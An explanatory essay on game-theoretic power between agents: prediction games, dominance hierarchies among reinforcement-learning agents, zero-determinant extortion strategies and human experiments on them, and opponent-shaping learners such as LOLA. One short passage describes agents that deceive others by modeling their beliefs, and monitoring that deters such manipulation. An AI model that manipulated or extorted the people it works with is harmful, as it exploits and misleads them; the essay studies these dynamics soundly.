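The handicap disappears if the predicted driver doesn't know about the prediction. With the payoffs above, two drivers who randomise in equilibrium each go straight two-thirds of the time and earn about 1.67 on average. A driver who could secretly foresee the other's choice would never crash and would earn about 2.33. But the driver he predicts would earn more, about 3.67, because he swerves whenever she goes straight.

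In *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, Brams and Kilgour (2017) studied games in which one player predicts the other's choice more accurately than a coin toss and acts on the prediction. They found that in many games whose only equilibrium is bad for both players, a predictor that everyone knows about can bring about a cooperative outcome that is better for both.

Suppose, for example, that the worker has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, but her employer would rather pay her for working than cheat her. He gets 3 for paying a worker who works, 2 for cheating her, 1 for withholding the bonus from a slacker and 0 for paying a slacker. Without prediction, she slacks, he withholds the bonus and each gets 1. If he predicts her choice correctly with probability *p*, she can expect 3*p* from working and 5 − 4*p* from slacking, so she does better to work whenever *p* is above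 5/7, or about 71%. With perfect prediction, each gets 3. His ability to predict her choice is a form of influence that she lacks, but here it supports cooperation and she gains from it.

To deceive another agent, a deceiver has to model what its target believes, and often what the target believes about the deceiver. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) cites earlier research in which agents that could reason at both levels beat opponents that reasoned less deeply, while further levels added little.

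A less sophisticated agent can protect itself without learning to reason as deeply as its opponent. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) describes agents that model others less deeply but watch for behaviour that looks anomalous. In two kinds of repeated game, this monitoring reduced the deeper reasoners' advantage and deterred manipulation.

### Hierarchies that programs learn

In a game of chicken, a driver doesn't have to throw away her steering wheel to make the other driver swerve if he already expects her to go straight. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) tested whether learning programs would develop such expectations by themselves.

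The experiment used 300 populations of six agents. Each agent had its own neural network and used a common reinforcement learning algorithm, which adjusts behaviour by trial and error to raise the agent's reward. In each episode, the agents met in random pairs and played one round of chicken. An agent could see only its opponent's number, from 0 to 5, before choosing "hawk" (go straight) or "dove" (swerve). No agent was stronger than another, and rank was not part of the reward.

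| | Other plays dove | Other plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays dove | 0, 0 | −2, 5 |
| Agent plays hawk | 5, −2 | −10, −10 |

Rachum and colleagues measured an agent's aggressiveness towards another as the share of their meetings in which it played hawk. They counted one agent as dominant over another if its aggressiveness towards the other was more than 0.55 higher than the other's towards it. For example, if agent 2 plays hawk in 90% of its meetings with agent 5, and agent 5 plays hawk in 10% of them, the difference is 0.8, so agent 2 is dominant.

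The populations settled into stable hierarchies, but the hierarchies varied. Six agents form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible patterns of dominance. The 300 populations produced 248 different patterns, and no pattern appeared more than three times. Only 17 of the 248 contained a loop, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. Which agent ended up at the top seems to have depended on chance early in learning.

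The hierarchies depended on agents recognising one another, because an agent that can't tell its opponents apart can't yield to some and not others. Replacing some of the opponents' numbers with random ones reduced the differences in aggressiveness, and replacing more of them reduced the differences further.

The hierarchies could also pass to newcomers. Rachum and colleagues replaced some of the trained agents in a group with untrained ones. When two trained agents joined four newcomers, the newcomers typically reproduced about 80% of the dominance relations among the agents they had replaced, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The researchers explain this partly by punishment. A trained agent keeps playing hawk against its former subordinates' replacements, so a newcomer that plays hawk back gets −10. That doesn't fully explain how newcomers learn to treat each other. A newcomer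 that meets a lot of hawks may become more timid with every agent, including other newcomers.

If every pair keeps strictly to its order, the average payoffs per round in a hierarchy without loops are as follows:

| Rank | Opponents dominated | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 5 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Bottom | 0 | −2.0 |

The average payoff in the hierarchy is 1.5. The agents would get 0 each if they all played dove, and about −0.8 each if they all randomised in equilibrium. The hierarchy therefore raises the group's total, mainly by avoiding fights, but it leaves the lowest agent worse off than either alternative would. That agent can't refuse to play, and playing hawk would lower its payoff from −2 to −10.

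How much the group gains from a hierarchy depends on the payoffs chosen for the game. Here, a dominant agent and a subordinate get a total of 3, while two doves get nothing. In the drivers' version above, both arrangements give a total of 6, so a hierarchy would be no better for the pair than mutual restraint. If mutual restraint gave each driver 4 instead of 3, the hierarchy would be worse.

The experiment shows that one agent can come to dominate another, in the biologists' sense, without being stronger or cleverer. It is harder to say whether this is domination in the philosophers' sense. Each agent can impose −10 on the other by taking −10 itself, so their capacities are equal and only their habits differ. On Schmidt's view this might be mutual domination, like that of the two gunslingers. But the subordinate is learning in a population where others nearly always answer a challenge with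 hawk, and it can't discuss a change with anyone. The others' habits keep it subordinate, much as customers keep an employer from hiring across caste lines.

Rachum and colleagues used only one learning algorithm, and the ranks kept changing in preliminary runs with faster learning. They report similarities to groups of hens and mice, but they chose the learning rate in the mouse comparison to maximize the match, so that match is weak evidence of a common mechanism. They suggest that language-model agents trained to maintain social relationships might form similar hierarchies, but they didn't test this.

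### How a lead grows

An agent that gains a small advantage can use it to get a bigger one. In the bargaining example, the employer gets 7 and the worker 3. Suppose he can save and she can't, because she needs all 3 to live on. Each year he spends some of his income on machines that raise his exit option by 1. If they keep dividing the gain equally, the results are:

| Year | His exit option | His share | Her share |
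|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 1.5 |

She has not become worse at her job, and he has made no threats. The gap would widen even if she could save too. If each of them raised their exit option by a tenth of their income, his would rise by 0.7 and hers by 0.3, so in the second year he would get 7.2 and she would get 2.8.

If exit options matter only when someone would use them, as Binmore and colleagues argue, his savings start to reduce her share later. They each get 5 until his exit option exceeds 5, and after that each further unit he saves reduces her share by one. An observer could see several years of equal shares and wrongly conclude that his savings did her no harm.

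Reputation can accumulate in a similar way. Biologists use "winner effect" for a winner's tendency to win its next fight, and "loser effect" for a loser's tendency to lose its next one. Bystanders may also back down from an animal they have seen win, so one victory can affect its relationships with animals that took no part in the fight.

The stronger side's advantage won't inevitably keep growing. Emerson would expect a worker whose share keeps falling to look for other work, join a union or stop caring about the job, and she has more chances to leave when employers compete for workers. Whether these responses work depends partly on what the stronger side can do with its gains. The employer could spend his on better machines, but he could also make it harder for her to leave by buying the only other firm in town.

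### Would capable agents need hierarchies?

People tend to use one word, "power", for all these advantages. In *Three Notions of “Power”*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth separates three things that it can mean:

- dominance, which the Chinese emperor Zhu Di had when foreign envoys made a show of submission to him, although he often sent them home with gifts worth more than the ones they had brought;
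- bargaining power, which a founder of Instagram gained when Facebook bought the company for $1 billion, although it had only 13 employees to command;
- the ability to get what one wants, which the farmer Benjamin Jesty had in 1774 when he protected his family from smallpox by giving them cowpox, in the same year that smallpox killed the king of France.

Wentworth defines dominance by who backs down, as biologists do. He thinks it evolved as a simple way for animals that aren't very clever to avoid damaging fights. He thinks more capable agents, including future AI systems, would have little use for it and would instead rely on trade and on solving problems themselves.

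One commenter thought that he had this backwards, because defence, law and taxes all rest on dominance and will still matter when agents are cleverer, while insight like Jesty's will become less scarce. The commenter defines dominance as a credible ability and willingness to impose costs on particular agents, so a robber with a gun has it whether or not his victim shows submission. An agent can also turn dominance into bargaining power, as when the robber takes a wallet, or do the reverse by using money to buy a gun.

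Wentworth replied that decisions in a large company wait for the attention of a few people at the top, who can't know everything their staff know. A market passes much of that information along in prices, at least where people can divide the work into standard goods that a buyer can check. If a single AI system could keep track of everything, he added, it could do the work itself and wouldn't need subordinates.

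This is a good argument against long chains of command, but a weaker one against the commenter's kind of dominance. Wentworth accepts that a society of capable agents might need somebody with a monopoly on force to protect property and enforce contracts, which he describes as a single layer of dominance with markets underneath. On the republican view, even a single enforcer dominates everyone else if nobody can check it, however freely the others trade with one another.

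Another commenter doubted that the strongest agents would dominate anybody. A person who drives a bulldozer over an anthill hasn't won a contest with the ants and may not have noticed them. In Emerson's terms, an agent that needs nothing from others has no reason to seek their obedience. It could still harm them, but domination is most likely where the stronger agent has some use for the weaker one.

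The game that Rachum and colleagues used is a simple test of Wentworth's view. If two agents could toss a coin before each round to decide who plays hawk, each would earn 1.5 a round on average, and their combined earnings would be the same as in a hierarchy. Neither would gain by disobeying the coin, since the loser of the toss would get −10 instead of −2 and the winner would get 0 instead of 5. So agents that can agree to toss a coin don't need a hierarchy to avoid fights. But an agent that could commit to playing hawk in every round would do better to refuse the coin toss. It would earn 5 a round instead of 1.5, because the other agent would have to yield every time.

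## Can one player force another to cooperate on unequal terms?

An employer in a prisoner's dilemma with a worker can make her work only by committing to a rule under which his next move depends on hers. Committing to a single move, which can win a game of chicken, doesn't help him.

The best-known rule of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It gives both players the same average score in a long game. Game theorists generally assumed that no comparably simple rule could enforce an unequal division. Then the computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson found one, which they described in their 2012 paper, *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*.

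### Tying two scores together

Suppose the employer and the worker play one round of the prisoner's dilemma a week, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and no fixed end. Each remembers only the previous week, which had one of four outcomes: both cooperated, only the employer did, only the worker did, or neither did. A strategy is then a list of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome.

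Together, the two lists determine how likely each outcome is in a given week, given the outcome of the week before. In the long run, each outcome normally occurs in a stable share of weeks, and a player's average score is the sum of the four payoffs weighted by those shares. For example, if both players cooperate in half the weeks and both defect in the other half, each averages 2.

Press and Dyson wrote any weighted sum of the two average scores as a determinant, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. A determinant is zero whenever one column of the grid is a multiple of another. In their grid, one column depends only on the employer's four probabilities and another only on the payoffs and the chosen weights. The employer can therefore choose probabilities that make the first column a multiple of the second, which forces the weighted sum to be zero whatever the worker does. Press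 and Dyson called such rules zero-determinant strategies.

An extortion strategy is a zero-determinant strategy that enforces

his average score − 1 = χ × (her average score − 1)

where 1 is the payoff for mutual defection and χ, the extortion factor, is at least 1. With these payoffs, the employer has to cooperate with the following probabilities:

- 1 − 2φ(χ − 1) after both cooperated;
- 1 − φ(4χ + 1) after he paid and she slacked;
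- φ(χ + 4) after he withheld the bonus and she worked;
- 0 after both defected.

The number φ sets how readily he changes his behaviour, and can take any value above 0 up to and including 1/(4χ + 1). If χ is 1 and φ is 1/5, the four probabilities are 1, 0, 1 and 0, which is tit-for-tat. The fair rule and the extortionate ones therefore belong to the same family, and an extorter differs from a fair player only in being somewhat less likely to cooperate after the other player has cooperated.

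### The threefold case

Suppose the employer wants three times the worker's gain and sets φ at 1/26, the middle of its range. The table gives his rule. Each player's gain is their payoff minus 1, the payoff for mutual defection.

| Last week | Chance that he pays this week | Change in his paying | His gain last week | Her gain last week | His gain minus three times hers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
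| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| He paid, she slacked | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 | 4 | −13 |
| He withheld, she worked | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 | −1 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column is the chance that he pays this week, minus 1 if he paid last week. In every row, it equals the last column divided by 26.

This is enough to prove the result without determinants. The employer can't stop paying twice without starting again in between, so the number of times he starts and the number of times he stops never differ by more than one. Over a long game, the changes in the third column must therefore average zero. The last column must then average zero too, so his average gain is three times hers.

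This argument doesn't depend on the worker's strategy, so the relation holds however complex her strategy is and however many past weeks it takes into account. *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (Ueda, 2026) shows that it holds even if the averages never settle, as they wouldn't if she worked for 2 weeks, slacked for 6, worked for 18, slacked for 54 and so on. The paper also gives a limit on the error in a game of any length. In the threefold case, the employer's expected total gain can differ from three times the worker's by at most 26 points, which is about 0.43 points a week over 60 weeks and 0.05 over 500.

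If the worker always works, the outcome each week depends only on whether he pays or withholds. Let *c* be the share of weeks in which he pays. He pays after 11/13 of the weeks in which he paid and after 7/26 of the weeks in which he withheld, so *c* = (11/13)*c* + (7/26)(1 − *c*), which gives *c* = 7/11. He averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, and the worker averages 21/11, or about 1.91.

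Together they earn 5.64 a week, compared with 6 if both always cooperated. Measured from the 2 they would earn by always defecting, they keep 91% of the possible gain, and he takes three-quarters of it. The same calculation for other extortion factors gives:

| Extortion factor | Weeks in which he pays | His score | Her score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
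| 2 | 75% | 3.50 | 2.25 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 64% | 3.73 | 1.91 | 5.64 |
| 5 | 53% | 3.94 | 1.59 | 5.53 |
| 10 | 44% | 4.13 | 1.31 | 5.44 |
| Without limit | 33% | 4.33 | 1.00 | 5.33 |

Raising the factor reduces the pair's combined payoff fairly little as long as she keeps working. But she gains less from working as the factor rises, and at the limit she gets no more than she would by slacking every week.

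*Autocratic Strategies for Iterated Games with Arbitrary Action Spaces* (McAvoy and Hauert, 2015) extended the result from games with two possible moves to games in which players choose how much to cooperate. Suppose each player can donate any amount up to a maximum, and a full donation takes 1 from the giver's payoff and adds 3 to the other player's. An extorter who always donates either the maximum or nothing can enforce a payoff three times that of an opponent who uses the whole range, provided that each round has at least a 60% chance of leading to another.

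### What the extorter does not control

The employer's rule fixes how the two divide their gain, but the worker decides how large it is. If she slacks every week, both average 1, so both gains are zero and the three-to-one relation still holds. Press and Dyson prove that no zero-determinant strategy lets a player set his own score in the prisoner's dilemma.

The employer can, however, set her score. If he cooperates with probabilities 2/3, 0, 2/3 and 1/3 after the four outcomes, in the same order as before, she averages 2 whatever she does. By choosing other probabilities, he can fix her score anywhere from 1 to 3. He can't push it below 1, since she can always get that much by slacking. Press discovered rules like this when his search program kept crashing. He had written it assuming that a player's strategy affects her own score.

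He has about as much power over her payoff as anyone can have within those limits, but it doesn't let him control her behaviour. He averages 3.67 if she always works and 0.75 if she always slacks, while her score is fixed either way, so she has no reason to prefer one to the other. To get her to work, he has to make her score depend on what she does. Press and Dyson suggest that he could do this slowly, by watching her over many rounds and then raising or lowering her fixed score. An extortion strategy makes her score depend on her behaviour without his having to watch her at all.

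### Giving in and refusing

Press and Dyson expected extortion to work against an opponent who keeps adjusting her behaviour to raise her own score and treats the employer's rule as fixed. Many learning programs fit this description.

Suppose the worker slacks every week, then tries working once after a week in which both defected. This lowers her payoff by 1 that week, because he never pays after mutual defection. But there is a 7/26 chance that he pays the following week. If he does, and she has gone back to slacking, he pays for two weeks on average, including the first, before he stops. Each paid week gives her 4 more than mutual defection. On average, she therefore gains 7/26 × 2 × 4, or about 2.15, and loses 1, so she learns to work after mutual defection more often.

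Press and Dyson simulated an extorter with a factor of 5 against opponents who used various methods to improve their scores in small steps. In every run, the extorter reached the maximum of 3.94 and the opponent ended up with 1.59. They did not prove that such small improvements always lead to full cooperation.

A worker who realises that the employer could change his rule can instead treat it as an offer in an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Slacking lowers her payoff by 0.91 a week compared with giving in, but it lowers his by 2.73. If he responds by switching to a fair rule, she gets 3 a week instead of 1.91, so five weeks of fair treatment would make up for six weeks of slacking.

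Refusal is worthwhile only if the employer is paying attention. Press and Dyson advise an extorter facing an adapting opponent to fix his strategy and stop paying attention, and if the employer has done that, refusal just makes her poorer. As in Schelling's bargaining examples, being out of reach helps him. *Outlearning extortioners* describes how the extorter's opponent can also commit to a fixed rule. These "unbending" strategies can lead a learning extorter back towards fairness.

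The employer and the worker face the same payoffs, so she could have used the same rule against him. If both used it, neither would cooperate again after a round in which both defected, and each would average 1. His advantage comes from committing to the rule against someone who adapts. Extortion is therefore a doubtful case of domination under definitions that require unequal power, although he meets one of McCammon's conditions by making refusal worse for her than cooperation.

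If both players know about these strategies, they can use their equal power over each other's scores to protect an agreement to cooperate. Press described a treaty under which each sets the other's score at 3 and lowers it for a time if the other breaks the agreement. Neither could gain by cheating, because neither controls their own score.

### Extortion in a population

The title of Press and Dyson's paper encouraged larger claims. The writer William Poundstone concluded that cleverness and unfairness triumph after all, in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012), an online discussion of the result. He was contrasting this result with the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980, which tit-for-tat won.

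The mathematician Karl Sigmund and the biologist Martin Nowak replied in the same discussion that Press and Dyson's "evolutionary" opponents only adapt individually, whereas evolution happens in a population where successful strategies spread. As a strategy spreads, its users meet each other more often, and two extorters who each insist on gaining more than the other both gain nothing.

Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, called the mathematics astounding but objected to the publicity, arguing that extortion can beat tit-for-tat only if we change what counts as winning. Tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent in a single match, but it does well in tournaments because both sides score highly in many of its matches. Extortion is good at outscoring a single opponent, preferably one who adapts, and against tit-for-tat it leads to permanent mutual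 defection.

The biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin tested this with a tournament of about 20 strategies. Their twofold extorter won more matches than any strategy except one that always defects, but it also came second to last in total points, again just ahead of permanent defection. They had more success with a "generous" zero-determinant strategy, which enforces

3 − its score = 2 × (3 − the opponent's score)

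so that its user bears two-thirds of any shortfall from full cooperation. According to Shulman, one way to do this is to cooperate after every round in which the opponent cooperated, after 1/8 of the rounds in which only the opponent defected, and after 1/4 of those in which both did. The generous strategy's total was about one percentage point better than that of the next most similar rule, a forgiving version of tit-for-tat.

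Strategies that fix the opponent's score have the same weakness in a population. Suppose some players, the controllers, use a strategy that holds every opponent to a score of 2, while others use "Pavlov", which repeats its last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. A controller beats a Pavlov player 2.45 to 2. But two controllers hold each other to 2, while two Pavlov players settle into cooperation and score 3 each, so Pavlov players score higher on average whatever the mix of the two. Pavlov took over the population in simulations with 1,024 players.

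Controllers do better if they can recognise and cooperate with each other. Against players who always defect, they then need to make up only 20% of the population to take over. If the defectors also learn to recognise and cooperate with each other, the controllers need 69%.

*Evolution of strategies in iterated games* summarises the literature in similar terms, describing extortion as powerful for an individual but unstable in a population. Extortion can still persist, depending largely on the other strategies present. Threefold extorters earn 3.73 from players who always cooperate and 1 from each other, while those cooperators earn 1.91 from extorters and 3 from each other. The two types do equally well when extorters make up four-ninths (44%) of the population. This share is 29% for twofold extorters and 62% for fivefold extorters. If the cooperators use tit-for-tat instead, extorters earn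 1 from everyone and die out.

### Do people give in?

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 first-year biology students each play 60 rounds against a computer program. Each side received 30 cents if both cooperated and 10 cents if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 50 cents and the cooperator nothing. The program used one of two extortion strategies, with factors of 3 and 1.5, or one of two generous strategies. According to a later reanalysis, *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, the students knew only that they would play many rounds against the same opponent, not that it was a program.

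The extorting programs outscored the students, as the theory requires. But the students cooperated in only 34.2% of the rounds against extorters, compared with 67.7% against generous programs, although both kinds of program rewarded cooperation to a similar degree. By the last ten rounds, cooperation had reached 76% against the generous programs and about 40% against the extorters. A third of the students facing extorters never cooperated in those ten rounds, compared with only one of the 30 facing a generous program.

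The threefold extorter therefore earned less than the more generous program, averaging 19.2 cents a round compared with 23.7. It would have earned 37.3 cents from a fully cooperative opponent. Judging by their total earnings, the students averaged about 13 cents against the extorter and 28 against the more generous program. The students and the extorter thus achieved about 30% of the possible joint gain, while the students and the more generous program achieved about 80%.

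Hilbe and colleagues interpret the students' refusal as costly punishment. A student who cooperated ten percentage points less often against the threefold extorter lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the extorter 2.9 cents. More than half of the participants said afterwards that concern for equality had affected their decisions.

A simpler explanation is that the students were returning what they received, with no wish to punish. They cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% after it had defected. People who mostly reciprocate will cooperate less with anyone who cooperates less. An extorter also never cooperates first after mutual defection, so the student has to risk getting nothing to restart cooperation. A generous program sometimes cooperates first. The experiment shows that the students resisted extortion in practice, but not how many of them knew they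 were doing so.

A later experiment with 256 students separated two possible reasons for the result. The students, in eight groups of 32, played either the threefold extorter or the more generous program for 60 or 500 rounds, and half of them knew they were playing a computer. The extorter earned more than the generous program only when students knew this and played 500 rounds, averaging 2.94 against 2.26 in the usual payoffs. The two programs did about equally well when students knew but played 60 rounds, and the generous program earned more at both lengths when students didn't know.

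In the long games against a known computer, students facing the extorter cooperated in 56% of the first 100 rounds and 76% of the last 100. Press and Dyson's argument predicts this, since nobody can shame or persuade a fixed program, and a student who understands that has no reason to refuse to cooperate. But people may also mind unfairness less when it comes from a machine, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

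Extortion still produced a lower joint score than generosity. If the enforced relations held exactly, students averaged about 1.65 against the extorter and 2.75 against the generous program, for joint scores of 4.59 and 5.02. The extorter gained mainly by taking a larger share of the total.

Unlike a computer running a fixed strategy, a person can give up on extortion when the other player resists. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people do try to extort each other, but succeed only in games where extortion can be part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

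People also hold out longer if they gain something by winning. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes an experiment that publicly offered one randomly chosen player in each pair a bonus for outscoring the other. Milinski (2021), in *Extortion*, reports that many of these players became extorters. In all but one of their groups, the extorters returned their partners' cooperation less and less as the game went on, even when the partners tried to discipline them by defecting. Without the bonus, generous play prevailed.

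### When one player can replace the other

An employer in a real firm can dismiss a worker who refuses his terms, which is a more obvious advantage than commitment. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, gave one player this power and compared the results with groups without it.

In each group, one "double player" played separate prisoner's dilemmas with two "single players" for 60 rounds. The 29 groups with replacement also had a third single player, who started out waiting and earned nothing until swapped in. After every ten rounds, the double player could swap one of the active single players for the one waiting. The other 17 groups had no third single player. The students saw everyone else's moves and did not know how long the game would last.

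The power to replace people raised joint earnings. Double players earned 24.3 cents per interaction with it and 20.7 without it, while single players earned 19.4 and 18.8. The small difference for single players was not statistically significant, so nearly all of the extra money went to the side with the power. The single players' figures count only the rounds in which they were active. The player on the sidelines helped to discipline the others but bore much of the cost. Over the whole game, the three single players in groups with replacement averaged about 13 cents each per round.

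Hilbe and colleagues classified a double player as an extorter if they cooperated at least 10% less than the single players and the more cooperative single player still earned more than the less cooperative one. Of the 29 double players who could replace people, 13 met both conditions, compared with 1 of the 17 who couldn't.

| Groups with replacement | Double player cooperates | Single players cooperate | Double player's payoff (cents) | Single players' payoff (cents) |
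|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an extorter | 37.1% | 59.2% | 27.1 | 16.1 |
| Without an extorter | 51.9% | 51.9% | 22.1 | 22.1 |

Groups with an extorter earned almost as much in total as groups without one, 43.2 cents per interaction compared with 44.2. But the extorters took about 74% of the gain above mutual defection, close to the 75% of the threefold case. More than half of the extorters' earnings came from rounds in which they defected against someone who cooperated.

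Single players had good reason to comply. If a single player had cooperated in half the rounds or fewer, the double player replaced them 51.3% of the time, compared with 17.4% of the time for the others. The least cooperative single player in a group with an extorter earned €4.59 over the whole game, compared with €7.53 in a group without one. The few who tried to resist an extorter usually lost their places soon afterwards. In questionnaires, many of those replaced seemed to regret their early moves.

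This is good evidence that the power to replace people makes extortion more common. It is weaker evidence for how much players gain by extorting, because Hilbe and colleagues did not assign players to be extorters, and their definition selects double players who cooperated less than their partners. Such players tend to earn more than their partners, whatever their reason for cooperating less. Not every double player exploited this power, since 16 of the 29 did not meet the definition.

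Milinski calls extortion a "prosocial" strategy because extorters mostly cooperate and induce others to cooperate. That fits the threefold calculation, where 91% of the joint gain survives, and to some extent the groups with replacement. It doesn't fit the 2014 experiment, where the students wouldn't go along with extortion and most of the gain was lost as a result. Even when players do go along, their cooperation is partly compliance, because they fear being replaced.

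He also estimates that about 40% of people in the real world may be potential extorters who seem nice. The figure comes from a few experiments, mostly with students, that gave some players a bonus or a power that made extortion attractive. He connects it to the share at which extorters would stop spreading in a population, but as calculated above, that share varies widely with how much they demand. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* reports a related experiment, in which people voted for representatives who got other groups to meet a shared target while contributing less themselves. People who would not extort others themselves might therefore still elect someone who does it for them.

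### If the worker can leave

In the replacement experiment, only the double player could end a relationship. Kangas (2026), in *Strategic Exit and Unilateral Control*, studies the case where the weaker player can leave after any round. He proves that with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, no strategy then lets one player alone guarantee an exact relation between the two players' total payoffs.

The threefold rule shows why. If the employer pays and the worker slacks for a week, his gain minus three times hers falls by 13, and he relies on later weeks to make up the difference. If she quits that Friday, he can't. Any relation he can still enforce between their totals also depends on how many weeks she stays. For instance, if he always pays, twice his total plus three times hers equals 15 times the number of weeks, whether she works or slacks, but this doesn't secure him a larger share.

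Kangas's theorem concerns exact relations, though, and an approximate one is enough for an extorter. The argument about starting and stopping still works if the worker chooses when the game ends, so on average her departure can change his threefold share by at most 26 points in total, which is small over several years. The right to leave protects her mainly if she has something better to go to.

If the worker could get 2 a week elsewhere, she would leave an employer who set an extortion factor of 3, because she could get at most 1.91 from him. Her best score under a factor χ is (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ), so to keep her the employer has to lower the factor to 8/3, where she gets 2 and he gets 3.67. An outside offer of 2.5 would bring the factor down to about 1.56, and an offer of 3 would leave him nothing to extort. A worker who can get only 1 elsewhere still does slightly better by staying, however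 high he sets the factor.

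## What happens when learning agents shape each other's learning?

An extorter fixes a rule and lets the other player adapt to it. When both players keep adapting, each learns from an opponent whose behaviour its own past actions have partly shaped. The simplest such player is a naive learner, which improves its own reward while treating the other players as fixed.

### Why naive learners defect

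Suppose the employer and the worker are both naive learners, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each week the worker works with probability *w*. The employer pays with probability *r* if she worked the week before, and never pays if she slacked. He therefore pays in a share *rw* of the weeks, and their long-run averages are:

his score = 1 + 4*w* − *rw* − *rw*²

her score = 1 + 4*rw* − *w* − *rw*²

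A naive learner calculates how its score would change if it adjusted its own number slightly, then moves that number in the direction that raises its score. Raising *r* changes the employer's score at a rate of −*w* − *w*², which is never positive, so he cuts *r* for as long as she does any work. Raising *w* changes the worker's score at a rate of 4*r* − 1 − 2*rw*. If both numbers start at one half, her rate is 0.5, so she works more at first. Once *r* falls below a quarter, her rate is negative however much she works. She ends up slacking every week, and he never pays. His calculation left out the effect of his cuts, which taught her to slack.

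In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) found the same result when each player had five probabilities to adjust, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Each player received −1 a round when both cooperated, −2 when both defected, 0 for defecting alone and −3 for cooperating alone. Across 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 a round.

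Naive learners sometimes escape the dilemma. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) finds that purely selfish learners do so when members of a population learn at different speeds. It also cites earlier work in which selfish learners reached the best joint outcome through rare, random meetings in a large population. But two naive learners who face only each other typically end up defecting.

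### Looking one step ahead

Foerster and colleagues' method, LOLA, adds the missing effect. A LOLA agent assumes that the other player is about to take one naive learning step, and adjusts its own policy to do well after that step. For the employer, the rule is:

change in *r* = δ × [effect of *r* on his score + η × (effect of *w* on his score) × (effect of *r* on her rate)]

The first term in the brackets is the naive one. The second multiplies how much he gains when she works more by how much a higher *r* strengthens her incentive to do so. That incentive is already a rate of change, so its response to *r* is a second derivative. His learning step has size δ, and he assumes hers has size η. With more than one number per player, the factors become vectors and matrices.

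When *r* and *w* are both one half, the first term is −0.75. More work from her raises his score at a rate of 3, and raising *r* increases her rate by 3 per unit, so the second term is 9η. If η is above one twelfth, he raises *r*, whereas a naive employer would cut it. If she learns more slowly than that, the bonuses cost him more than he gains by shaping her learning.

Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 in the same test, and 81% of their behaviour was consistent with tit-for-tat, compared with about 21% for naive pairs. Foerster and colleagues also tried an agent that expected its opponent to use LOLA. Against a LOLA agent, it scored −1.17 and its opponent scored −1.14. The extra anticipation made both worse off than an ordinary LOLA pair.

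LOLA's assumption about the other player is false whenever that player also uses LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting to being shaped. A LOLA agent also needs to know or estimate the other's policy parameters. Foerster and colleagues tested this in the Coin Game, where two agents collect red and blue coins, and an agent loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to each other's parameters, and about 60% when they had to estimate them from behaviour.

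### Multiplying advantages

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, replaced LOLA's second derivative with a product of estimates that many learning programs already make. An action's advantage is how much better it is for a player than that player's average prospects in the same situation. An ordinary learner takes actions with a positive advantage more often. Advantage Alignment uses an adjusted figure:

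own advantage now + βγ × (sum of own past advantages) × (other player's advantage now)

Here β sets the strength of the shaping, and γ is a discount factor, which also gives older events less weight in the sum.

Suppose paying the bonus has an advantage of −1 for the employer and 2 for the worker, and βγ is 0.5. If the employer's past advantages add up to 1.5, the adjusted figure is −1 + 0.5 × 1.5 × 2, or 0.5, and he learns to pay more often. If they add up to −1.5, the adjusted figure is −2.5 and he learns to pay less often. He therefore rewards the worker when things have been going well for him and punishes her when they haven't. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way consistently learned something close to tit-for-tat.

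The derivation assumes that the other player tries to maximise its own return and is more likely to choose actions it expects to bring high returns. Duque and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition on the policies, LOLA's extra term is also built from products of the two players' advantages. The new method avoids LOLA's imagined learning step but still has to estimate what each action is worth to the other player. In a bargaining test, they made every player's values public because their method would otherwise have had an unfair edge over ordinary learners.

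They also tested Advantage Alignment in a game where seven agents pick apples that regrow only if other apples remain nearby. Five copies of their agent played alongside two agents that over-harvested. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a trained exploiter scores 1, the copies averaged 1.63 each, compared with 0.94 for the best alternative. The 1.63 comes from the best of ten trained agents, so it may overstate how reliably the method works. Later researchers tried to reproduce Advantage Alignment for a tournament and left it out after it failed their checks.

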